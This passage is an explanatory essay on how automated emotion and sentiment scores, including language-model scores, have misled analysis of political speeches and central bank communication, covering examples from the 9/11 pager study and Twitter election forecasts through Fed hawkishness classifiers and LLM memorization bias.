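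A theory of emotion could at least determine the order of the axes, so that analysts don't choose it themselves. The psychologist Robert Plutchik arranged eight emotions in a wheel, with similar ones next to each other and opposites, such as joy and sadness, on opposite sides. Semeraro, Vilella and Ruffo (2021), in *PyPlutchik*, argue that a row of bars hides this arrangement because it separates the first and last emotions, which are neighbours on the wheel. They also criticise radar charts, partly because the outline merges separate emotions. Their software draws a flower in which the length of each petal represents the score for one emotion.

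This is a good argument for a circle if the analyst accepts Plutchik's theory and scores his emotions. Hope is not one of the eight, but suppose an analyst puts it in anticipation's place. The order around the wheel would then be joy, fear, sadness, disgust, anger and hope. With axes that start at 0, speech A's area would be 52.4, almost the same as B's 52.6. A fixed order stops analysts from picking an order that suits their argument, but readers still can't learn from the areas how the speeches differ.

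A radar chart of emotion scores is most defensible when an analyst wants to find speeches with similar profiles in a large collection. Each speech should have its own small chart, with the emotions in the same order and on the same fixed scale in every chart. A different type of chart is better for supporting a claim that one speech is angrier than another.

### The same scores as a dot plot

A dot plot puts all the scores on one straight scale. In the plot below, each letter marks a speech's score, and the line through it shows the 95% range of 1.6 points on either side, cut off at the ends of the scale:

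```
          1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9
Anger                           ------A----
                  ------B------

Fear                        ------A------
                  ------B------

Disgust                 ------A------
                  ------B------

Sadness     ------A------
                  ------B------

Joy       ----A------
                  ------B------

Hope      ----A------
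                  ------B------
```

The profile is still easy to see. Speech A is to the right of B on the first three emotions and to the left on the last three, while B's position is the same on all six. But the ranges overlap on every emotion except anger, so anger is the only clear difference. If the analyst moves joy up to second place, only one pair of lines moves. The chart has no area to misread, and each speech has separate lines for its error ranges.

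Checking whether two ranges overlap is a strict test, because these ranges separate only when the scores differ by more than about 3.2 points. For a single comparison planned in advance, such as fear, the analyst could plot the difference between the two scores instead. The difference for fear is 2.5 points, with a range from 0.2 to 4.8. This range excludes zero, even though the separate ranges for fear overlap in the plot above.

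Editors may find a dot plot dull. Morin-Chassé thinks bar charts are dull too and suggests livelier alternatives. A lollipop chart replaces each bar with a thin stick and a dot. A radial column chart arranges bars around a centre, which keeps the circle but removes the polygon. To compare several profiles, he recommends small charts side by side with the same order and scale. Radial columns still look somewhat different when their order changes, and readers may pay too much attention to pairs that happen to sit opposite each other.

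Showing the error ranges matters more than the choice between these designs. Monash University's *AI maps leaders' emotions during federal election debate* reports that, in an Australian debate in April 2025, a language model found optimism in 46% of Anthony Albanese's speaking turns and 25% of Peter Dutton's, and worry in about 40% of both men's. The announcement gives neither a margin of error nor the number of turns. If we treat the turns as a random sample and assume that each man had 50, the 21-point gap in optimism has a margin of error of about 18 points. With 25 turns each, the margin would be about 26 points, and the gap could be due to chance. These margins don't include the model's mistakes, so the real uncertainty is greater.

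## Where have automated scores misled political analysis?

Few people recheck published scores, so nobody knows how often errors in them have led to false conclusions about politics. The two best-known failures date from before large language models, when analysts counted words and names. In two newer cases, a language model assigned the scores, and the problem was more with what people claimed about the scores than with the scores themselves.

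### The angry pagers of September 11

In November 2009, WikiLeaks published messages sent to American pagers on September 11, 2001. According to the University of Mainz's *Sadness, fear, anger*, the collection had 573,000 records and 6.4 million words, from more than 85,000 pagers. The psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff used it to track the country's emotions through the day. They ran the messages through LIWC, the word-counting program, and calculated the percentage of words in each half hour that expressed sadness, anxiety or anger.

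The psychologists concluded in their 2010 article that people "steadily became angrier", as quoted in the teaching handout *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*. PBS NewsHour's *Text Messages Study Shows Fear Turned to Anger on 9/11* (2010) went further and reported that anger words "dominated communications as the day wore on". This was an exaggeration, because LIWC had found between 16,000 and 17,000 anger words in the whole collection, or about one word in 400.

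The psychologist Cynthia Pury then examined the messages and reported, in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis* (Pury, 2011), that many of the anger words came from machines. According to Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, 36% of them were in nearly identical messages telling someone to reboot a computer. Each message included the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC counts as anger. Back and colleagues knew that the data contained many technical codes, so they had counted only words that LIWC recognised. This filter did not remove "critical" because it is an ordinary English word.

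Such messages can create a false trend. Suppose people's messages in one half hour contain 10,000 recognised words, and 50 of them, or 0.5%, are anger words. If a computer adds 60 reboot messages, each with ten recognised words including one anger word, there are now 110 anger words out of 10,600, or just over 1%. Anger seems to have doubled, although nobody is angrier. If the computer sends more of these messages as the day goes on, anger will seem to rise all day.

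*2.3.9 Dirty*, a section of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, attributes the reboot messages to a single automated pager. Without that pager, the rise in anger disappears. The large sample did not prevent the error, because this one pager out of 85,000 supplied more than a third of the anger words.

Pury found the error by chance. The Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought* describes her as a courage researcher who had not set out to test the anger finding. A simple check of face validity would have exposed the error, because about 36 of 100 randomly sampled anger words would have come from nearly identical messages.

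According to Pacific Standard, Back and colleagues accepted that their study had a serious flaw. They replied in *Automatic or the people?* (2011). The reboot messages do not explain the study's other result, that words for sadness and anxiety stayed fairly steady. But that result may reflect how people use pagers, mostly for short practical messages, more than how Americans felt. The pager data are not evidence that Americans became angrier that day, though they may have.

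A current language model would probably recognise a reboot message as technical. But parliamentary records also contain repetitive text, such as procedural formulas and tributes that many members read out in the same words. Analysts can check for this problem by counting duplicates among the highest-scoring sentences.

### Forecasting a German election from Twitter

In 2010, Andranik Tumasjan and three colleagues published *Predicting Elections with Twitter: What 140 Characters Reveal about Political Sentiment*. They had collected about 104,000 tweets from the weeks before the German federal election of September 2009 that mentioned any of the six parties then in the Bundestag or their prominent politicians.

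Tumasjan and colleagues based their forecast on how often tweets mentioned each party and used no sentiment scores, although the paper's title suggests that sentiment predicted the result. A tweet that said "never vote for the Social Democrats" added as much to the party's forecast as one that praised it. Each party's share of the mentions differed from its share of the six parties' combined vote by an average of only 1.65 percentage points.

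Andreas Jungherr, Pascal Jürgens and Harald Schoen replied in 2012 with *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*. The original study had left out the Pirates, a new party concerned with internet freedom, because they had not won seats at the previous election. But the party had many supporters on Twitter, and when Jungherr and colleagues applied the same method to all the parties, the Pirates got the most mentions, though they had won just 2% of the actual vote. The size of the forecast's error also depended on which days' tweets the analyst counted.

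Tumasjan and colleagues therefore showed that mentions roughly matched votes for six established parties in one election, over one set of dates. This did not establish that the method could forecast an election, because an analyst working before the vote would have had to choose the parties and dates without knowing which choices would give a good match.

The sentiment analysis was a separate part of the study. Tumasjan and colleagues used LIWC to profile the parties and politicians from the language of the tweets, and judged the profiles by how well they matched what was already known about the campaign. The objection about the Pirates doesn't affect these profiles, but such a match tests only face validity.

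Daniel Gayo-Avello, Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj compared a word list's sentiment labels with human labels for tweets about a 2010 US Senate election in Massachusetts. The word list matched the human labels about 37% of the time, slightly more than the roughly one third expected from guessing among the three labels. Modern models label tweets far more accurately, but even perfect labels would describe only the people who tweet about politics, not the electorate.

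### Scoring presidential debates

*LLM-POTUS Score* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used language models to judge US presidential debates, and describes them as an "unbiased" alternative to human judges, who see debates through their own politics. A student writer made a similar claim in Columbia Political Review's *Unscripted* (2025). The writer did not want to listen to Donald Trump, so asked Gemini to create a program that would have a language model analyse his speech, and called this "an objective method". But party labels and politicians' names also affect language models' judgements, and someone who avoids the speech is less likely to notice the model's mistakes.

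The LLM-POTUS score is the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. They rate how well a candidate's policies suit the electorate's interests, how well the candidate's public image fits the identity of their target voters, and how closely the candidate's worldview matches that of their supporters. For the September 2024 debate, GPT-4o gave Kamala Harris a 4 on all three, for a score of 4.00. It gave Trump a 3 for policies and a 5 for image.

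Liu and colleagues present the score as a measure of debate performance, but two of the three ratings are about a candidate's own side. A candidate who delighted supporters and appalled everyone else could get a 1 for policies and a 5 for each of the other two. The average would be 3.67, closer to "good" than to "moderate" on the paper's scale.

The researchers used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to score one randomly chosen debate from each election between 2000 and 2024. The paper's results are the models' ratings of each candidate and the reasons given for them. It mentions real-time audience reactions and predicting election outcomes only as ideas for future work. Comparing the models with one another would not reveal an error they share.

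Election results would not have been a good check either. The models' training text included the winners of the first six elections, so matching those results would prove little. Only 2024 could have served as a test, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

One reason GPT-4o gave for rating Harris a 4 on policies was that she had committed to "rejoining international agreements like the Paris Accord". The United States had already rejoined the Paris climate agreement in 2021, when Harris was vice president. The model may have drawn on training data about the 2020 campaign instead of the debate transcript. The mistake is a reason to doubt that the score measured only the debate, though it doesn't prove that the 4 was wrong.

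A better test would use two debates between the same candidates, so that party also stays constant. In 2012, a CNN poll of viewers after the first debate found that 67% thought Mitt Romney had won and 25% thought Barack Obama had. After the third, Obama led by 48% to 40%. A score that measures performance should therefore be higher for Romney in the first debate and for Obama in the third. The study could not make this comparison because it used only one debate per election. Current models' scores may also reflect commentary on both debates in their training data, so it would be best to score new debates before any commentary or polls appear.

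### The 2026 analysis of Trump's speeches

On November 1, 2026, The New York Times published an analysis of how Trump's public language had changed since 2015. *Trump, 80, Shows Fresh Signs of Decline in Damning New Analysis* (Esposito, 2026) reports that the Times reviewed thousands of speeches, interviews, social media posts and schedules, and counted certain kinds of words. The Times also had an AI model score more than 6,500 speech passages for rambling and incoherence, using a guide based partly on manual review.

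Two Korean news reports add details. Jeong (2026), in *“트럼프 발언, 거칠고 장황해져”…비속어 10년 새 2.5배*, gives figures for rambling and the length of speeches. Kim (2026), in *“초등 수준 어휘·비속어 증가”... NYT, 80세 트럼프 인지력·자제력 저하 우려*, compares the reading level of Trump's language with its level ten years earlier. Together, the three reports give these results:

| Measure | About 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words per 10,000 words | 6 | 14 | 15 |
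| Absolute words such as "always" and "never" (2016 = 100) | 100 | about 113 | 119 |
| Rambling or hard-to-follow speech (2016 = 1) | 1 | about 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average length of a speech | 42 minutes | not given | 85 minutes |
| US school grade level of the language | about 4–5 | not given | 4–5 |

There is no particular reason to doubt these figures. Software can count swear words reliably, and other counts also show an increase. A Washington Post analysis, reported by Raw Story, found at least one vulgar term in 93% of Trump's second-term speeches, compared with 40% in the first year and a half of his first term. Longer speeches explain only part of this. Speeches doubled in length in the Times's figures, and if Trump swore at the same rate as before, we would expect that to raise the share from 40% to about 64%.

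The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Raw Story's *Deep dive probe into 9 years of Trump rallies reveals startling changes* reported that the Times reporter Peter Baker said in 2024 that Trump was swearing 69% more than in 2016. The 2026 figures imply that he swore more than twice as often in 2024 as in 2016. Rounding can't explain the gap, so the two analyses probably used different word lists or speeches.

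The scores for rambling depend much more on judgment, and neither Esposito nor Jeong reports how closely the model agreed with human readers on new passages.

Passages taken out of a speech can also seem less coherent than they do in context. In Language Log's *Is there evidence of senility in Trump's speech?*, the linguist Mark Liberman examined an answer from a 2024 town hall that critics had called incomprehensible. After correcting the transcript and restoring the remark Trump was responding to, he argued that the answer made sense. He also compared it with a passage from 2015 and found no clear evidence of a recent change. Two passages can't refute an analysis of 6,500, but an analyst could rescore some of the 6,500 with the preceding minute included to test whether context affects the scores.

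### From changed speech to "decline"

News outlets drew different conclusions from the same figures. The summary of IBTimes UK's *New Analysis of Trump's Speeches Finds More Profanity and Rambling* (2026) notes that the analysis "cannot determine why" Trump's language changed. Esposito's headline says he "shows fresh signs of decline". Kim's headline lists "elementary-level vocabulary" alongside concerns about his cognition and self-control, but the article says his vocabulary level is similar to what it was ten years ago, so it can't be evidence of decline.

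"Fresh" is also hard to justify. According to Jeong, rambling had barely changed since 2024, and eight of the nine additional swear words per 10,000 had appeared by then. The latest rise, from 14 to 15, could be due to chance. If each period had half a million words, the counts would be 700 and 750. If swear words occurred independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 38, so a gap of 50 would not be statistically significant. Swear words tend to come in bursts, which makes the uncertainty greater.

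Longer speeches could account for much of the increase in rambling. If the 2.5-fold increase is in the amount of rambling per speech, doubling the length would by itself double the amount, and rambling per minute would have risen by only about 24%. If the increase is in the share of passages that ramble, length could still matter, because a speaker may wander more in the second half of a long speech. Suppose Trump has always rambled for 10% of the first 42 minutes and 40% of any time after that. A 42-minute speech would then be 10% rambling and an 85-minute speech about 25%, or 2.5 times as much, with no change in how he speaks at any given minute. Comparing only the first 40 minutes of old and new speeches would test this explanation.

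Even a real change in how Trump speaks could be deliberate. He calls his digressions a "weave" of different stories, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's rhetorical walkabouts* (2024) reported. The historian Julian Zelizer told The Washington Post that Trump uses vulgar language to intimidate and attack opponents. The former ABC journalist Terry Moran thinks Trump is less sharp than he was and swears to excite the crowd instead. A count of swear words can't show which of these explanations is right.

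Esposito cites experts who say that more absolute words and more swearing can be signs of cognitive decline. Such signs reveal less if they are also common among people without the condition. Suppose that 30 of 100 politicians aged 80 have some cognitive decline, and that the use of absolute words has risen in 18 of those 30 and in 28 of the other 70. Among the 46 whose use has risen, 39% have cognitive decline, compared with 30% of the whole group. Analysts could collect real figures by scoring many ageing politicians over the same decade. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2024 that the psychologist James Pennebaker, who developed LIWC, had found that Trump's use of absolute words in interviews had risen by about 60%. Pennebaker said that all-or-nothing thinking had also increased in Joe Biden's language.

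Cognitive tests are more direct evidence of cognitive decline than speech is. Jeong cautions that changes in speech alone are not enough to judge someone's health, and reports that, according to the White House physician, Trump scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment in May 2026. This short screening test can miss mild problems, so a perfect score doesn't rule out decline. A full assessment by independent doctors, repeated over several years, could show whether his cognition has changed.

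## Where have automated scores misled market analysis?

Investors who score texts have an advantage over political analysts because they can soon check their scores against market prices, which reflect how other people took the same words. Such checks have shown that several reasonable-looking scores were misleading. In the earliest case, the word list used for scoring caused the error.

### Words that are negative only outside finance

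In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald counted negative words from a general dictionary compiled at Harvard in the annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Almost three-quarters of the matches were words that are not normally negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital", "board" and "liability". The negative words also included "vice", which in annual reports usually appears in the job title "vice president".

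Some of these errors also favoured certain industries. The Harvard list counts "cancer" and "crude" as negative, so a drug or oil company will get a more negative score than a software company that had an equally good year.

Loughran and McDonald compiled a list of 2,337 words that usually mean bad news in a company report, such as "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". Companies whose reports contained a larger proportion of these words tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing. The proportion of words from the Harvard list showed no clear relation to returns, so an analyst using only that list could have concluded that investors ignore the tone of annual reports. The Harvard list did much better when Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to words that appear in nearly every report, such as "cost".

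### Twitter mood and the Dow

In the same year, Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng published *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*. They used nearly ten million tweets from 2008 to calculate a daily positive–negative score and daily scores for six moods, including calm and happiness. The calm score seemed to help predict the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, a few days ahead. A forecast based on calm scores and past prices got the direction of the index right 86.7% of the time.

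That famous figure represents 13 correct forecasts over 15 trading days in December 2008. Past prices alone gave 11, and some other combinations of moods gave fewer than 11. The evidence that calm improved the forecasts of direction is therefore a difference of two correct forecasts.

The researchers also tested each of seven mood series at seven delays. With 49 tests and a 5% threshold, we would expect two or three significant results by chance. They found four, all for calm and at neighbouring delays, so a single coincidence could easily have produced all four.

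In *Shy of the Character Limit* (2017), Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav tried to reproduce the result with their own sample of tweets. They found no credible evidence that Twitter mood could forecast the index from day to day.

By then, Derwent Capital Markets, an investment firm in London, had already tried the idea with a hedge fund based on Twitter mood. The firm reported a gain of 1.86% for July 2011, and the Financial Times reported the following year that the fund had closed after about a month of trading. One month's return is too little to distinguish skill from luck, and there seems to be no public record covering a longer period.

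### Why good news can mean higher interest rates

Central bank statements move markets because they contain hints about future interest rates. In market slang, a *hawkish* statement leans towards higher rates and a *dovish* one towards lower rates. General sentiment is a poor measure of how hawkish or dovish a statement is.

In *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence*, a 2026 conference paper on the language of the US Federal Reserve, Yao, Chai and colleagues give the example of a "strong" labour market. In an overheated economy the phrase is hawkish, because rising wages could push up inflation. In a weak economy, they argue, it may be dovish and suggest that no rate rise is coming soon. The second reading is debatable, since a strong labour market also weakens the case for a rate cut. But a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the speaker is describing an overheated economy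 or a weak one.

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, gives a clearer example in *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025). The sentence "price pressures are rising" is good news if inflation is below the central bank's target and bad news if it is above, but it is hawkish either way.

The Bundesbank therefore scores the two qualities separately with a system called MILA, built on the language model Llama 3.1 70B. MILA first works out from the text whether inflation is above or below target. It then labels each sentence, taking into account that background, the latest interest rate decision and the preceding sentences. Here are three of its labels for sentences from press conferences of the European Central Bank (ECB):

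| What the sentence said | Interest rates | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation within the euro area is still high because of wages (October 2024) | Hawkish | Negative |
| Inflation has fallen to 1.7%, below the 2% target (October 2024) | Dovish | Negative |
| The rise in inflation is probably temporary (September 2021) | Moderately dovish | Positive |

The first two sentences come from the same press conference. A sentiment score treats them alike, although they point to opposite interest rate decisions.

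### How accurately models label hawkishness

In *Monetary Policy Communication According to Artificial Intelligence*, Geiger, Kanelis and colleagues (2025) compared MILA with word lists. On sentences from ECB speeches, MILA's sentiment labels were 96% accurate. Loughran and McDonald's list, which had corrected the Harvard list's mistakes in company reports, was 76% accurate. On minutes from eastern European central banks, MILA's hawkishness labels were 84% accurate, compared with 43% for a word list designed for central bank texts.

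These tests gave MILA single sentences without their context. They are good evidence that MILA beats word lists, but they can't show whether using the economic background improves its labels. The team was still working on a test of that.

Yao and colleagues do have evidence that economic reasoning helps. They trained the model Qwen3-14B to trace how the development described in a sentence would affect the economy, then infer what the Fed should do. On Fed texts from 1996 to 2022, the full system had an F1 score of 0.74, versus 0.65 for the same model trained without these additions. Most of the gain came from the economic reasoning. GPT-4.1, without any special training, scored 0.68.

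The specialised system also estimated its own uncertainty. Its F1 score was 0.78 on sentences where that uncertainty was fairly low and 0.44 on the rest, so an analyst could pass the uncertain ones to a person. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the specialised system on press conferences, perhaps because the meaning of an answer often depends on earlier questions.

Even a correct label for hawkishness may not match the market's reaction. In October 2022, the ECB raised interest rates by 0.75 percentage points and did not change its outlook for further rises, yet yields on two-year German government bonds fell by 0.2 points. MILA's sentiment score for that press conference was extremely low, and the Bundesbank suggests that the ECB's pessimism about the economy caused the fall, which is plausible because a weak economy would eventually need lower rates. But the Bundesbank singled out this press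 conference partly because the reaction was so surprising, and explaining one such case afterwards is easier than predicting the next.

### Hawkish press conferences and falling rate expectations

*The Fed's Fine-Tune* (Byun, Fees and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, makes the comparison with prices on a much larger scale. The Fed's interest rate committee usually publishes a statement at 2 p.m., and the chair begins a press conference half an hour later. The paper includes market data for 259 statements and 85 press conferences, and also covers 226 speeches by Fed chairs.

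They trained a classifier to label each paragraph as hawkish, dovish or neutral, and then calculated a net score for the whole text:

net score = (hawkish − dovish) / (hawkish + dovish)

The score is 1 if every paragraph with a leaning is hawkish, −1 if every such paragraph is dovish, and 0 if every paragraph is neutral.

The scores do contain information about interest rates. The table compares them with the federal funds rate, the short-term rate that the Fed targets:

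| | Statements | Press conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores that are exactly −1, 0 or 1 | Over three-fourths | About one-fourth |
| Correlation with the current rate | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Highest correlation with a later rate | 0.79, seven meetings ahead | 0.87, nine meetings ahead |

The 0.87 is weaker evidence than it looks because interest rates move in long cycles. The press conferences began in 2011 and cover only about two periods of rising rates, so they are far from 85 independent tests. A stricter test used only data available before each forecast. In that test, adding the statement's score to the latest interest rate improved forecasts for up to eight meetings ahead. The forecasts also beat a version of the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and unemployment.

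Traders need to predict how expectations will change, which is harder. Byun and colleagues measured these changes using futures contracts whose prices reflect the interest rate investors expect a year ahead. They compared prices 10 minutes before each event with prices 20 minutes after.

During the rate rises of 2022–2024, press conferences that were hawkish overall often led investors to expect lower rates. On June 15, 2022, for example, the Fed raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points, and the expected rate a year ahead rose after the statement but fell after the press conference. A trader who had bet on higher rates whenever a press conference scored as hawkish would often have lost money.

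Speeches were even less useful. The researchers found no statistically significant relation between how hawkish a speech was and how the market reacted, and 76% of speeches moved expectations by less than 0.03 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that they included speeches on every subject. But they also found no significant relation for statements, which are always about interest rates.

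### What a net score leaves out

Byun and colleagues attribute the reversals to new content in the press conference. Investors have already read the statement by then, so they react to what the press conference adds. In 2022–2024, this new content was often dovish.

Suppose a statement has four hawkish paragraphs and no dovish ones, for a net score of 1. The press conference then has 28 hawkish paragraphs, four dovish ones and many neutral ones. Its net score is (28 − 4) / 32, or 0.75, which looks strongly hawkish. But if the 28 hawkish paragraphs only repeat the statement's message, the new information is in the four dovish ones.

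Investors' expectations can also make a score misleading. The market's reaction depends on the difference between what the chair says and what investors expected, but the net score measures only what the chair says. If investors expected a press conference to score 0.9, a score of 0.75 is a dovish surprise.

The formula also ignores neutral paragraphs, so a text with one hawkish paragraph and 49 neutral ones gets a 1, the same as a text with 50 hawkish paragraphs. This helps explain why the scores of short statements are so extreme. When the researchers scored statements by sentence instead of by paragraph, the scores varied more, but their highest correlation with later rates was still only 0.80.

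The explanation fits the reversals, but other causes are possible. In a 2023 study of Fed press conferences, Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Tho Pham and Oleksandr Talavera found that share prices tended to rise when the chair's voice sounded more positive, even after they accounted for the words and the Fed's decisions. Some reversals might come from the chair's delivery, which transcript-based scores don't measure. Analysts could test the first explanation more directly by checking whether the difference between the two scores, 0.75 − 1 in the example, predicts the market's reaction better than the press conference's score alone.

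### Tools for reading Kevin Warsh

Banks were selling such scores well before this research. JPMorgan introduced a Hawk-Dove Score in April 2023, when the Fed's score was 20. Fortune (2023) reported that a score of 20 signalled more rate rises. The Fed did raise rates twice more that year, but one correct signal during a long series of rises is little evidence of skill.

Demand for automated scores grew in 2026, when Kevin Warsh became chair of the Fed and began to say less about future policy. Gary Richardson, an economist and former Fed historian, expected investors to "try to do anything they can" to work out the Fed's thinking (UC Irvine, *'WarshGPT'*, 2026).

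WarshGPT, a chatbot from the investment firm F/m Investments, doesn't score tone. Despite its name, it runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. According to the firm's *How We Built WarshGPT* (2026), the software searches more than 1,750 passages from Warsh's speeches, essays, testimony and Fed meetings, and the model answers questions using only the passages found, which it must cite. It won't forecast interest rates.

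F/m Investments says that testers tried and failed to make the chatbot produce forecasts, invented quotations and investment advice. These tests checked the chatbot's restrictions, but the firm has not published a measure of how often its answers represent Warsh's views correctly, or how well those views match what he has done as chair. Over a third of the passages come from Fed meetings between 2006 and 2011, and he may have changed his mind since.

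The Swiss bank UBS scores tone. It introduced a tool called Deep Speak in a paper, as City AM's *UBS creates AI tool to monitor interest rate cuts* reported, and now offers clients a dashboard that tracks the tone of Fed policy. After Warsh's first press conference in June 2026, the UBS strategist Elena Amoruso told clients that his remarks on policy were "overwhelmingly hawkish", according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *用AI撬开沃什的嘴？* (2026).

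According to the same report, UBS counted only 5% of what Warsh said as being about policy, compared with 27% at a typical press conference by his predecessor, Jerome Powell. A score for Warsh therefore depends on very few sentences. If each man spoke 300 sentences, 15 of Warsh's and 81 of Powell's would be about policy. If 80% of each man's policy sentences were hawkish, and we treat them as a random sample of his views, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points for Warsh and 9 for Powell.

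Another tool, described in UVA Darden's *What Did Kevin Warsh's Fed Debut Reveal?* (2026), rates each Fed statement from −3 to +3 and shows what has changed from the previous few. This design is sensible if markets react to new content. But Warsh's first statement had only about 130 words, less than half the usual length, so some of the change in tone could simply come from leaving things out.

The next Fed meeting did not settle whether UBS's reading was right. On July 29, the Fed left rates unchanged for the fifth meeting in a row (Lazzaro, S&P Global, 2026), but markets had expected this, and a chair can be hawkish without raising rates at the next meeting. Stocks and bonds fell after Warsh was vague about future rate rises, then recovered within days, according to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed* (2026).

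The Star's *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025) reports that UBS, which has more than two decades of data, argues that changes in tone come before changes in interest rates and market prices, sometimes by several months. To judge this claim, an investor would need to know how often the tone changed without a later change in rates or prices. There seems to be no public comparison of the dashboard's readings of Warsh with later decisions or prices.

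The scores could also become less useful as more people rely on them. According to the same article, the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, uses an AI tool to check how his speeches will come across. If central bankers adjust their wording until it gets the score they want, the score will partly measure their editing. The Bundesbank also warns that investors who rely on similar models may all interpret a speech the same way, which could make markets more volatile when the models are wrong.

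### Tests on events that the model remembers

Another weakness of long historical records is that a language model scoring them may have been trained on text describing what happened next, as with Chamberlain's speech. This can make a worthless trading strategy look profitable.

Suppose a model can predict the direction of the next rate change from a speech 55% of the time. If it has also memorized the outcomes for 40% of the speeches in a historical test, it will predict 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 55% = 73% of them correctly. On new speeches, its accuracy will fall to 55%.

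Hartwig, Schäfer and Jüngling (2025), in *Decoding Central Bank Communication*, used ChatGPT-5 to score 201 documents from the Fed and the ECB. They report that the model captured changes in tone up to six months before interest rates moved. The documents date from 2019 to 2024, so the model's training data could have included all of those rate changes. The result may still be right, but the test can't show whether the scores reflect only the text or also information about later rate changes.

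In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could recall exact past values of economic indicators and stock indexes. Telling the models to ignore everything after a certain date did not prevent this. Removing names from the text was not reliable either, because the models could often identify the company.

Hindsight is a concern for the journalist Joe Weisenthal's ranking of Fed speeches, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash compares anonymised speeches in pairs. Weisenthal also measures each speech against the average for its quarter, which should remove any effect of hindsight that is equal for all speeches from that quarter. It would not remove the effect of any information the model has about individual speakers.

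The size of the bias varies. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and colleagues trained models only on text available before each test period. These models predicted the next day's share returns from news about as well as a much larger ordinary model, so hindsight seems to have added little to the larger model's results. A model may well remember a famous series of rate rises better than one company's share price on an ordinary day.

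The classifier used by Byun and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. Its underlying model, DeBERTa V3, dates from 2021, so the original training text can't have described the rate rises of 2022–2024. Later training on Fed texts could have introduced hindsight, but hindsight has less scope to affect a small classifier that only labels paragraphs than a chatbot with broad knowledge of history.

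The safest test is to publish each score before the outcome is known and keep the failures in the record. Analysts could do this with Warsh's press conferences. If a tool correctly predicts the direction of the market's reaction 65% of the time, they would need about 85 press conferences, or more than ten years at eight a year, for an 80% chance of showing that it does better than a coin toss. Testing the same tool on several central banks would be faster.
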